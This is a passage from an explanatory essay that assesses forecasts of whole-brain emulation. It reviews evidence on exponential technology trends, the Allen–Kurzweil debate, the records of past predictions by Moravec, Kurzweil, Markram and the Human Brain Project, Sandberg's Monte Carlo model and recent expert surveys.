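where k is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. When N has reached 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is still 99% of what it was at the start, and at 10% it is still 90%. Noisy data would hardly reveal the difference, yet a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling has only 3.3 doublings left. A good exponential fit to the past therefore doesn't tell a forecaster how much growth remains. Kurzweil's forecasts depend on a new S-curve taking over each time one levels off.

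If science advances by unpredictable leaps, as a critic might argue, that is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates. It doesn't mean the goal is further away, because the true date could be earlier or later than he predicts.

### How well exponential forecasts have done

Researchers can test a forecasting rule by fitting it to the data available in some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever made; the engineer Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936.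 Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind.

Forecasts got worse the further ahead they went. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected solar electricity for homes to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The uncertainty grew from a factor of two in each direction to a factor of about five.

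Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. For the other 53 they made 6,391 forecasts, each from only the last five yearly changes in cost and reaching up to 20 years ahead. In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. Later shocks don't cancel earlier ones, so the cost wanders away from its trend line. After τ years the expected squared error is roughly

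K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m the number of yearly changes in the data. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend in the first place, and shrinks as the forecaster gathers more data.

Real errors grew at about this pace, though they were larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's full formula allows for that. Applied to their figures for four technologies, it gives these errors for a forecast 20 years ahead:

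| Technology | Cost halves every | Typical error | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 10 months | 3,500-fold | 10 |
| Hard drives | 14 months | 16-fold | 5 |
| Transistors | 17 months | 6-fold | 4 |
| Solar panels | 7 years | 3-fold | 12 |

Transistors got cheaper so quickly that a sixfold error in forecasting their cost amounts to only four years. This is good evidence for the computing half of Kurzweil's argument. A forecaster who knew how much computing a task needs could probably have predicted to within several years when that much computing would become affordable. However, Farmer and Lafond found signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. The errors would also be larger if the trend broke in a way unlike anything in the data.

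These databases also include only technologies that somebody already makes and whose costs have been recorded for years. The studies therefore test how quickly existing products get cheaper, not when a new kind of product will first work. Whole-brain emulation doesn't exist yet, so it has no past prices to fit a curve to.

### Exponential at what rate?

Technologies that improve exponentially do so at very different rates. Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared 28 fields of technology and found yearly improvement of about 3% for electric motors and about 65% for optical communication. Performance takes over 20 years to double at 3% and little more than a year at 65%. A usable forecast of exponential improvement in brain scanning therefore needs a rate measured from scanning itself rather than assumed from other technologies.

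It also matters what drives the curve. Suppose that the total number of units ever made, x, grows as e^(g×t), and that cost falls as x^(−b), as in Wright's law. Then

cost ∝ e^(−b×g×t),

which is exactly the generalised Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production of most technologies did grow exponentially, so the two laws made nearly the same forecasts. They even tend to fail together: in most cases, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors have the same sign and a similar size.

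Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions about a technology that few people buy. Under Moore's law it gets cheaper as time passes, while under Wright's law it gets cheaper only as more of it is made. If each doubling of total production cuts the price by 20%, going from 10 brain-mapping microscopes to 10,000 cuts the price by about 90%, but going from 10 to 20 cuts it by only 20%. Chip makers have a far larger market to learn from than makers of brain-mapping equipment, so computing could stay on its curve while the equipment that only neuroscientists buy falls behind.

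### Airliners stalled and DNA sequencing jumped

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. In 1958 the Boeing 707 began carrying passengers at nearly 600, so speed had doubled about every 13 years. Airliners now cruise slightly slower than the 707 could. If speed had kept doubling at that rate, they would fly at more than 20,000 miles an hour, close to the speed a rocket needs to escape from Earth.

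Passenger planes stopped getting faster while the underlying technology was still improving. Engineers knew how to build faster ones, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so supersonic flight burns much more fuel per passenger, and many countries banned it over land because of the noise. Airlines competed on ticket prices instead. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, the record for the fastest aircraft of any kind rose by 16 miles an hour each year until 1956 and by 129 a year from then until 1976. Brain simulation could stall in the same way if the machines exist but nobody wants to pay for the runs.

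Progress in DNA sequencing, by contrast, sped up abruptly. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funds. The cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, halving every 20 months. Then laboratories switched from reading DNA fragments a few at a time to machines that read millions in parallel. Within four years, the cost had fallen about 900-fold, to under $8,000, a drop that would have taken 16 years at the old rate.

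After 2011 the cost fell more slowly again, and sequencing a genome still cost about $500 in 2022. Extending the trend from before the switch would have given a forecast of about $15,000 for 2022, thirty times too high, while extending the trend from the four fast years would have given about a hundredth of a cent. Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project as his example of steady doubling, but the years just after it show that a forecast based on a single stretch of the curve can be far too high or far too low.

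Mapping connectomes may now be at a similar point, since barcodes and AI tracing could suddenly cut its cost. If they do, neuroscientists will get a mouse connectome decades sooner than the long-run trend implies, but the next drop in cost may not follow as quickly.

### How common are jumps?

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for jumps in 38 historical trends. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in the five years after its last record, it made 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a 95-year jump.

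Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, clear jump. But the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among ordinary trends is probably lower. Even in this sample, large, clear jumps made up only 14% of progress on average. Chess programs and the capacity of transatlantic cables improved quite smoothly. *A prior for technological discontinuities* discusses a separate look at 50 technologies, which found "big" jumps in 12 of them.

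Some jumps happen when steady progress crosses a threshold. In 1903 an aircraft could fly about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft speed and range then improved without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when two British airmen crossed non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped by centuries' worth of progress, although nothing about aircraft had changed suddenly. Anyone who had tracked their range could have predicted the crossing.

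Other jumps come from unexpected discoveries. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The highest temperature at which one worked had risen by about 0.4 degrees a year, and physicists understood their theory to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1987 a newly discovered ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin. Extrapolation could not have predicted this jump, which equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

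Fast growth often follows a jump. In 15 of the 38 trends, the pace changed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that still needs checking. Long stalls also occur. After the pyramids, people built nothing taller for nearly 4,000 years. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and nobody built a bigger one for around forty years.

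Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, jumped far more often than other trends, averaging 4.6 jumps each compared with 0.7. An engineer can set a record for one feature by sacrificing others. Izhikevich's 2005 brain simulation is comparable to the *Great Eastern* in this way. It sacrificed speed for size and had far more neurons than IBM's 2009 model. Records for neuron count therefore make a poor trend line, because they depend so much on what a team is willing to sacrifice.

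### More researchers for every doubling

A curve can also stay smooth because people keep working harder to maintain it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates how much research has gone into Moore's law. It divides chip companies' total research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year throughout, so each researcher contributed a much smaller share of the growth by the end.

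Chip makers managed about 21 doublings in that time, so the 18-fold rise in researchers means that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last. With a first doubling of two years, a thousandfold gain would then take 39 years rather than 20, and a millionfold gain about 190 years rather than 40.

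This counts against Kurzweil's "double" exponential, which assumes that extra spending shortens the doubling time. Spending did rise, but it only kept the doubling time from getting longer. The estimate is rough, because chip companies also research things other than density, and a faster chip can be valuable even if it isn't denser, but an 18-fold rise is too large to dismiss. However, a field can sustain exponential progress through decades of increasingly hard problems if its workforce grows fast enough. AI systems that do research could supply some of that growth.

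### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves applied a similar idea to the brain in their 2011 *MIT Technology Review* essay "The Singularity Isn't Near". The singularity is the point at which machines surpass human abilities, which Kurzweil expects in about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that reaching it requires better software as well as faster computers, and that writing this software requires a deep scientific understanding of the mind.

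They doubted that this understanding would come at an exponential pace. *Existential risk from AI*, a set of notes, quotes their essay's description of scientific progress as slow laboratory work with "unpredictable flashes of insight" and an occasional new theory that makes researchers reconsider what they thought they knew. They also thought the work gets harder as it goes on, which they called the complexity brake. In the passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". They accepted that this effect must eventually end, because a brain has a finite number of neurons.

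Allen and Greaves didn't think copying a brain would get around the problem. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argue that a modeller with an excellent scan would still need to know how the scanned parts behave. They compare this to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy.

A brake on understanding could coexist with exponentially improving tools. Suppose that research capacity doubles every five years, and that each new step in understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. Then scientists complete one step every five years, and understanding grows in a straight line. If each step takes four times as much work as the last, they complete one every ten years. If it takes only 15% more, they complete one a year. The pace depends on how quickly the difficulty rises, which Allen and Greaves did not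 measure.

Kurzweil replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read his book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post on the exchange, quotes his main arguments. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like Kurzweil's "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that they were confusing one technology with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, but as that limit approached, researchers put more effort into finding a replacement. The history of computing supports him on this point. Allen and Greaves's remark is true of any trend and doesn't help predict when this one will end, although past replacements don't guarantee another.

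Kurzweil also compared technology to a gas. The path of a single molecule is unpredictable, but the laws of thermodynamics describe the gas as a whole very precisely. He argued that individual projects are likewise unpredictable while the overall trend is not. The comparison works only for averages over many contributions. When a total is the sum of N independent contributions, its random variation relative to its size shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If each contribution varies by about its own size, the total varies by about 1% for 10,000 contributions but by 50% for four. The cost of computing reflects thousands of small improvements, whereas a theory of how memories form may depend on a handful of discoveries. Even for costs, the comparison overstates how predictable the trend is, because in Farmer and Lafond's model the cost of a whole technology wanders at random, as a single molecule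 does.

Kurzweil's other main argument was that the genome, which contains the brain's design, limits how complicated a brain can be. He estimated that the design takes up only tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. A brain with 100 trillion connections must therefore repeat a few patterns many times, so researchers would have far less to learn than Allen and Greaves suggested. This is a fair reply to the claim that every circuit needs its own explanation. But a short description can take a long time to decipher, especially when it describes how to grow a brain rather than how the finished brain works.

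The argument is also much weaker for emulation than for AI. Kurzweil conceded that experience adds a great deal of information to the design. Storing a human brain's synapses takes 2.7 petabytes, tens of millions of times his figure for the genome. Compression would narrow that gap, but a modeller reproducing a particular brain has to get the remaining information from the brain itself.

Lincoln Cannon, a philosopher and technologist, defended Kurzweil's conclusion differently in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. He is partly right, as the working replica of the 6502 microprocessor showed. An emulation may be possible without a theory of the mind, but it would still need rules for how its parts behave. Kurzweil himself told Allen that he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain without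 understanding how it processes information.

Neither side offered a way to measure progress in understanding. The biologist PZ Myers had made this complaint about Kurzweil a year earlier in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), saying that Kurzweil gave no baseline for how much scientists know, how much they need to know or how fast they are learning. AI Impacts makes the same criticism of Allen, whose essay describes slow progress without showing that it is too slow to finish by 2045. Kurzweil has the stronger case on the cost of computing, for which good data exist. Allen and Greaves are more convincing on the need for knowledge that faster machines don't provide, but that need could slow progress a lot or only a little.

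### Long plots and the choice of events

Kurzweil supports his law with a plot that covers a much longer period, from the first living cells to the personal computer. It shows how long ago each milestone happened and how much time passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which suggests that history has been speeding up for billions of years.

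But a list of memorable events will tend to produce such a line anyway. Suppose someone picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each gap is a tenth of the one before and the points line up perfectly. People tend to choose events roughly this way because they know the recent past in more detail. A historian in 1900 could have drawn the same plot with railways and telegraphs at the end, and it would have shown change becoming infinitely fast in about 1900.

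Kurzweil anticipated the criticism and combined fifteen lists from different authors and reference works. That reduces the influence of his taste, but all fifteen are retrospective and date from roughly the same time, so they share the bias.

His plots of computation per dollar are much better evidence, because each point is a machine with a known price and speed. Selection can still affect them, though. If a plot includes only machines that beat all earlier ones, the line can never go down, and a long pause in progress looks like a gap between two points. The studies of costs avoid much of this problem by using yearly data and testing forecasts against later years.

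### When progress depends on discoveries

A quantity such as the cost of an operation can follow a smooth curve because engineers can improve it a little at a time, and every small gain shows up in the data. Progress toward a goal that needs several discoveries may not be visible until the last one is made.

Suppose that an accurate brain simulation needs five discoveries, such as a learning rule or a way to infer a neuron's behaviour from its molecules, and that each has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that all five have arrived after t years is

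(1 − 0.95^t)^5.

The chance that the wait has ended is 1% after 10 years, 11% after 20 and 50% after 40. The wait has a one-in-four chance of being under 28 years and the same chance of being over 56. Nobody knows the real number of discoveries or how likely each one is, and the discoveries may not be independent. The example only illustrates how wide the range is compared with the error of about four years in a 20-year forecast of transistor costs.

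Faster computers could still shorten the wait by letting researchers test more ideas. If they doubled each yearly chance to 10%, the wait for even odds would fall from 40 years to about 19. But researchers cannot tell from computing trends how much a given increase in speed raises those chances.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that *MIT Technology Review*, the magazine that published the Allen and Kurzweil exchange, had a poor record of predicting breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests that forecasters would do better to follow components that have improved rapidly for decades, such as integrated circuits, and ask what each improvement makes affordable. Someone could have predicted the Atlantic flight of 1919 in a similar way, from the range of aircraft. For brain simulation, forecasters could follow the cost of mapping a neuron, the number of neurons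 recorded and the memory bandwidth available per dollar. Unlike aircraft designers, who knew how wide the Atlantic was, neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail a working emulation needs.

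## When do forecasts expect a simulated human brain, and how have earlier forecasts done?

Recent forecasts for the first simulated human brain range from the 2040s to the next century. People have been predicting dates since the 1970s, so we can check the older forecasts. Forecasts of when a computer would reach a certain speed have often been right to within a few years, at least for machines with large budgets. But every forecast of a realistic simulated human brain by a date that has now passed was wrong.

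### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec recalls that in 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^12 operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build a computer that powerful in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he expected machines to equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he didn't expect a project on Apollo's scale, and he estimated that it would take about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as nuclear weapons laboratories did.

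In the mid-1980s he stopped counting on a supercomputer for AI. He raised his estimate for the brain to 10^13 and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he raised the estimate again, to 10^14, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by about 2030.

Moravec's date slipped by more than 40 years, mostly because he assumed ever smaller budgets. His budget fell from $3 billion to $1,000, a factor of three million, and his estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold, so each dollar had to buy 300 million times as much computing. In 1974 he had noted that transistors got 100 times cheaper every decade. At that pace, a 300-million-fold improvement takes 42 years, which moves the date from 1984 to 2026.

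The computing power Moravec predicted arrived roughly when he said it would. The first machine to pass 10^12 operations per second was ASCI Red, at a nuclear weapons laboratory in 1996. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in 2025 for $999, does about 5.6 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations per second and twice as many with 16-bit numbers. Moravec's early dates for machines as capable as people were far too soon, though he did not forecast a brain simulation.

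Kurzweil's record on hardware is more mixed. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that reproducing what brain regions do would take 10^16 operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010. Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2020, but the RTX 5080 graphics card is about 180 times too slow. If speed at that price doubles every two years, closing the gap will take another 15 years.

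Kurzweil predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, with much of their design based on brain scans. Language models did arrive by then, but engineers trained them on text rather than copying them from brains. Kurzweil also called the end of the 2030s "a conservative projection" for uploading, which means copying a particular person's mind into a computer. That date is still ahead, but he assumed that $1,000 would buy 10^19 operations per second by the early 2030s. If the computing power $1,000 buys doubles every two years, it will reach that level around 2060.

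### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, who made forecasts about brain simulation itself, started the Blue Brain project in Lausanne in 2005, as soon as IBM had a computer with enough processors. In Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he recalls first asking IBM for one several years earlier, when "it was too early". By 2008 his team had a model of a newborn rat's cortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre across, with 10,000 realistically shaped neurons. When the team gave the model a simulated electrical pulse, activity spread between its layers much as it does in a slice of living tissue.

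In his 2009 TED talk, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, Markram described his mission as building a realistic computer model of the human brain. He concluded, "We can do it within 10 years," and said that if it worked, a hologram would address the conference. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes him as promising "a human brain", where the transcript has only "a brain", but the difference hardly matters because he opened the talk with the human brain as his goal.

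Markram told the audience that simulating the cortex took only a handful of equations and a very big computer. Simulating one neuron took about as much computing as a laptop provides, so he had used a supercomputer equal to 10,000 laptops. At that rate, a human brain would need the equivalent of 86 billion laptops, or 8.6 million times as much computing, which is 23 doublings. The fastest supercomputers were doubling in speed every 14 months at the time, so ten years would bring fewer than nine doublings. A slower simulation or a better program could have closed part of the gap, but at one laptop per neuron, the hardware was about 27 years away. That estimate doesn't account for how to get the data.

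Three years later, Markram (2012) gave more precise dates in a *Scientific American* chart headed "More Computer = More Brain". It put a complete rodent brain in 2014 and a complete human brain in 2023. He thought a petaflop/s machine could simulate a rat's 200 million neurons in cellular detail and an exaflop/s machine could do the same for a human brain.

An exaflop/s machine did arrive in 2022, but it would not have been enough. Fugaku, at 442 petaflop/s, simulated only the 9 million detailed neurons of the 2025 mouse cortex model, and ran 32 times slower than real time. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a one-exaflop/s machine of the same kind would simulate a human brain over 100,000 times slower than real time, assuming the model fitted in its memory.

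Markram agreed with critics that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion connections. He planned instead to work out the rules by which a growing brain wires itself, then have a computer apply them. Like Bostrom's similar shortcut, this might produce a typical brain but not a copy of a particular one. His team also still had to discover most of the rules.

### The Human Brain Project

Markram's article was partly a bid for money. The European Union was offering up to €1 billion over ten years to each of two large research projects, and his Human Brain Project, which started in October 2013, won one of the grants. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Markram said the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project,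 doubts it would have won the money without such an ambitious goal. Forecasts in grant proposals are therefore likely to lean towards early dates.

Many neuroscientists were sceptical from the start, and in 2014 the dispute became public. Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter urging the European Commission to reconsider the project before its next round of funding. They wrote that it was poorly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. A committee of independent specialists then recommended setting clearer goals and bringing back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive with a larger group. Markram told Scientific American that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be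 united under a single vision".

After that the project mostly built tools and databases. It had received €607 million by the time it closed in September 2023, and it had not simulated a human brain. Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million, but *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert panel's review for the European Commission, describes the whole amount as EU funding.

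The project did produce over 3,000 papers and a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions. Its researchers built a detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They also opened two kinds of brain-inspired computer, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, to outside users. In a trial with 356 patients at 11 French hospitals, doctors are testing whether a model built from a patient's brain scans helps surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. EBRAINS, the project's online collection of data and simulation tools, had about 8,500 returning users when the funding ended. A follow-up project, EBRAINS 2.0, runs until the end of 2026, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*.

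Pipa and colleagues judge the project a success, but they describe its objective as building a digital infrastructure for neuroscience, which it did well. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, had hoped for a coherent picture but told Scientific American, "I see bits of the brain".

Blue Brain continued separately until it closed at the end of 2024, by which time its goal was to model a mouse brain. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as having overcome most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The project's *Press Resources* list 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled. That is every neuron in a mouse brain but only about 40% of its synapses, ten years after the date on Markram's chart.

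| Forecast | What happened to the computing | What happened to the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974: 10^12 operations per second by about 1984, for billions of dollars | Arrived in 1996, for much less money | He did not predict one |
| Moravec, late 1990s: 10^14 for $1,000 by about 2030 | Within about a factor of two by 2025 | He did not predict one |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 by about 2020 | About 180 times short in 2025 | No model of the whole brain's functions copied from scans |
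| Markram, 2009: a brain within ten years | Far short, by his own yardstick | None by 2019 |
| Markram, 2012: rodent brain in 2014, human in 2023 | Exaflop/s machine in 2022, but too slow for this level of detail | Mouse model ten years late, no detailed human one |
| Igarashi and colleagues, 2019: realistic spiking networks of the whole brain on exaflop/s machines in the 2020s | Arrived in 2022 | Human-sized networks from 2024, with simplified wiring |

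The Human Brain Project wasn't a clean test of Markram's claim, because it got about three-fifths of the promised money and changed its goals early. A better-run project might have produced a detailed mouse model sooner, but it would still have lacked most of the measurements needed for a human one.

### Sandberg's model of the last missing piece

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, tried to put the uncertainty into numbers. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, wrote a program that makes up 100,000 possible futures from random draws and counts how often each outcome occurs. In each future it does the following:

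1. It draws the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrophysiology and varying by about one level. The roadmap's figures turn this into a computing requirement, C.
2. It draws a budget for the computer, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. It draws a random sample from historical data on computing per dollar and fits an S-curve to it. This gives the computing that a dollar will buy in each future year, M(t).
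4. It finds the year in which M(t) × B = C, when the project can afford the hardware.
5. It picks a year within the next 30 when work on scanning whole brains begins in earnest, and adds about ten years, give or take ten, for scanning to succeed.
6. Starting from the same year, it adds a much more uncertain time, with a spread of 30 years, for learning how to turn a scan into a working model.

Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready:

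arrival = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

Suppose the draws are detailed electrophysiology, which needs 10^22 FLOP/s according to the roadmap, and a budget of $100 million. The project then needs 10^14 FLOP/s per dollar. An H100 chip costs roughly $30,000 and does 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations per second, or about 2 billion operations per second per dollar. Computing per dollar must therefore improve about 45,000-fold, which takes about 15.5 doublings. At one doubling every 2.5 years, the hardware is ready in about 2065. If scanning is ready in 2045 and neuroscience in 2058, emulation arrives in about 2065, when the hardware is ready.

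Sandberg ran the model with two historical datasets, one by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee and an older one by the economist William Nordhaus.

| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Half of successful runs arrive by | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of successful runs | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
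| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| Runs in which hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

The choice of data barely changes the date but reverses the ranking of the bottlenecks. Much of the reversal occurs because Sandberg's percentages exclude runs that never produce an emulation. With Nordhaus's data, half of all runs fail this way because computing power levels off too early. In most of the remaining runs, hardware poses little difficulty. If we count the failed runs as limited by hardware, hardware is the obstacle in 65% of all runs with Koh and Magee's data and 67% with Nordhaus's.

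The forecast depends more on the assumed shape of the computing curve than on the data. When Sandberg fitted a plain exponential instead of an S-curve, the middle date moved to 2115, because the exponential followed the slow average growth of the whole historical record and missed the faster growth of recent years. He warns readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is mainly useful for showing how much the forecast depends on each guess.

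### How Sandberg's assumptions have held up

Computing has grown more slowly than the S-curves fitted to Koh and Magee's data imply. In the middle scenario, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10^26 instructions per second in 2100. Reaching that level from an H100's performance per dollar would take 58 doublings in 74 years, or one every 15 months, but recent doublings have taken 1.7 to 2.5 years. The middle scenario from Nordhaus's data needs a doubling only every four years, so actual growth lies between the two. Taken alone, the slower growth relative to Koh and Magee's curves would make hardware a more likely bottleneck than it is in the main version of the model.

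Better programs would bring the date forward. Event-driven simulation of a human brain with five-compartment neurons needs about 10^18 FLOP/s, one ten-thousandth of the figure Sandberg's model uses for electrophysiology. That saves 27 years at a two-year doubling time. The model leaves out memory, which determines how large a machine such programs need. Even so, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post written with help from an AI model, estimates that one such emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, they cost $300 million to $1.2 billion, so a project near the top of Sandberg's budget range could buy the hardware today.

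Neuroscience has progressed least, and Zanichelli and colleagues call a lack of data a more fundamental limitation than hardware. The chance that neuroscience knowledge will be the last requirement met is now probably above 35%, provided that something like a five-compartment model is enough. If an emulation must track proteins, the roadmap's requirement rises to 10^26 FLOP/s, and hardware will probably come last.

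Sandberg's ten-year figure for scanning looks optimistic unless AI helps a lot. The US National Institutes of Health launched its mapping programme in 2023 and hopes to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033, according to Schons. A human brain is over 2,000 times larger than a mouse's. Sandberg also noted that better scans would speed up neuroscience, an effect that is not included in his model.

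### Why it matters what comes last

If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, people would have plenty of warning. Scientists would already have accurate emulations of flies and then mice, and anyone could estimate when computers would be able to run a human one. The first human emulation would cost as much as the project could afford, between $1 million and $1 billion in Sandberg's model, and the price would then fall gradually.

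If knowledge comes last, computers keep improving while everyone waits. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $1 million in some year, but the missing discovery takes another d years. By then the same money buys

2^(d/T)

emulations, where T is the doubling time of computing per dollar. With a two-year doubling time, a delay of 20 years means about 1,000 emulations for $1 million instead of one. AI researchers call such a stock of spare computing a hardware overhang. Its owners could run many copies at once or, if the program divides well among more chips, run fewer copies faster than a living brain. The field could seem to have stood still for decades and then change the economy within a few years.

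Sandberg finds that spare computing power is less than a thousandfold in the most common cases but reaches several billionfold in the top quarter of his runs. He doubts those extreme cases, which occur when the brain turns out to be surprisingly simple and computing has grown for a very long time.

If scanning is the last of the necessary technologies to arrive, people may know how to emulate brains but have only a few scans to use. Early emulations would then be copies of a handful of individuals.

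There is already a small hardware overhang for human brain emulation and a huge one for flies. The forum post uses a forecast that the world will have computing power equal to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that could run 2,000 human brains, and 1% of it could run 20. A single GPU can simulate a fly's nervous system, so the same stock could simulate 40 million flies. If researchers learned how to make the fly model accurate, they would not have to wait for more hardware to run it.

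This also makes a complete surprise less likely. Researchers would probably test a new learning rule or a new way to infer a neuron's behaviour on worms and flies first, because the maps and computers needed to simulate them already exist. An accurate simulation of a worm would therefore be a better early warning than another record for the number of neurons simulated.

### Recent forecasts

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
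|---|---|---|---|
| Igarashi, from technology trends | – | about 2034 | later than 2044 |
| Schons, optimistic estimate | 2029–2034 (fly or larval fish) | 2030s | late 2040s |
| Neuroscientists, 10% chance | 2035 (worm) | 2045 | 2075 |
| Neuroscientists, 50% chance | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| Neuroscientists, 90% chance | 2055 (worm) | 2095 | 2200 |

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), Jun Igarashi, who led the 2019 simulation on the K computer, extrapolates trends in supercomputers, the classification of cell types, connectomes and recordings of brain activity. He estimates that a cell-by-cell simulation will be feasible for a mouse around 2034 and for a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. For humans he says only that it will probably come later. A marmoset has about nine times as many neurons as a mouse, so his dates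 imply that the number of neurons that can be simulated doubles roughly every three years. A human has about 136 times as many neurons as a marmoset, so at the same pace a human simulation would become feasible around 2066.

Schons bases his dates on conversations with dozens of experts and on cost trends. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish could be built within three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and a human one tens of billions. He presents the dates as optimistic and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. His range for the human brain therefore runs from the late 2040s to the end of the century.

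The neuroscientists' dates come from *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey answered by 312 people. Most were authors at a computational neuroscience conference, and some were specialists in how brains store memories. Each person gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers.

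Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference authors replied, so the sample may not be typical. The invitation didn't mention emulation, though, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for the idea were overrepresented. The only answer options after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never", so a median of 2125 could represent any year between about 2110 and 2137. But even the median date for a 10% chance of a human emulation, 2075, is decades after Schons's optimistic date.

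### Why the dates differ

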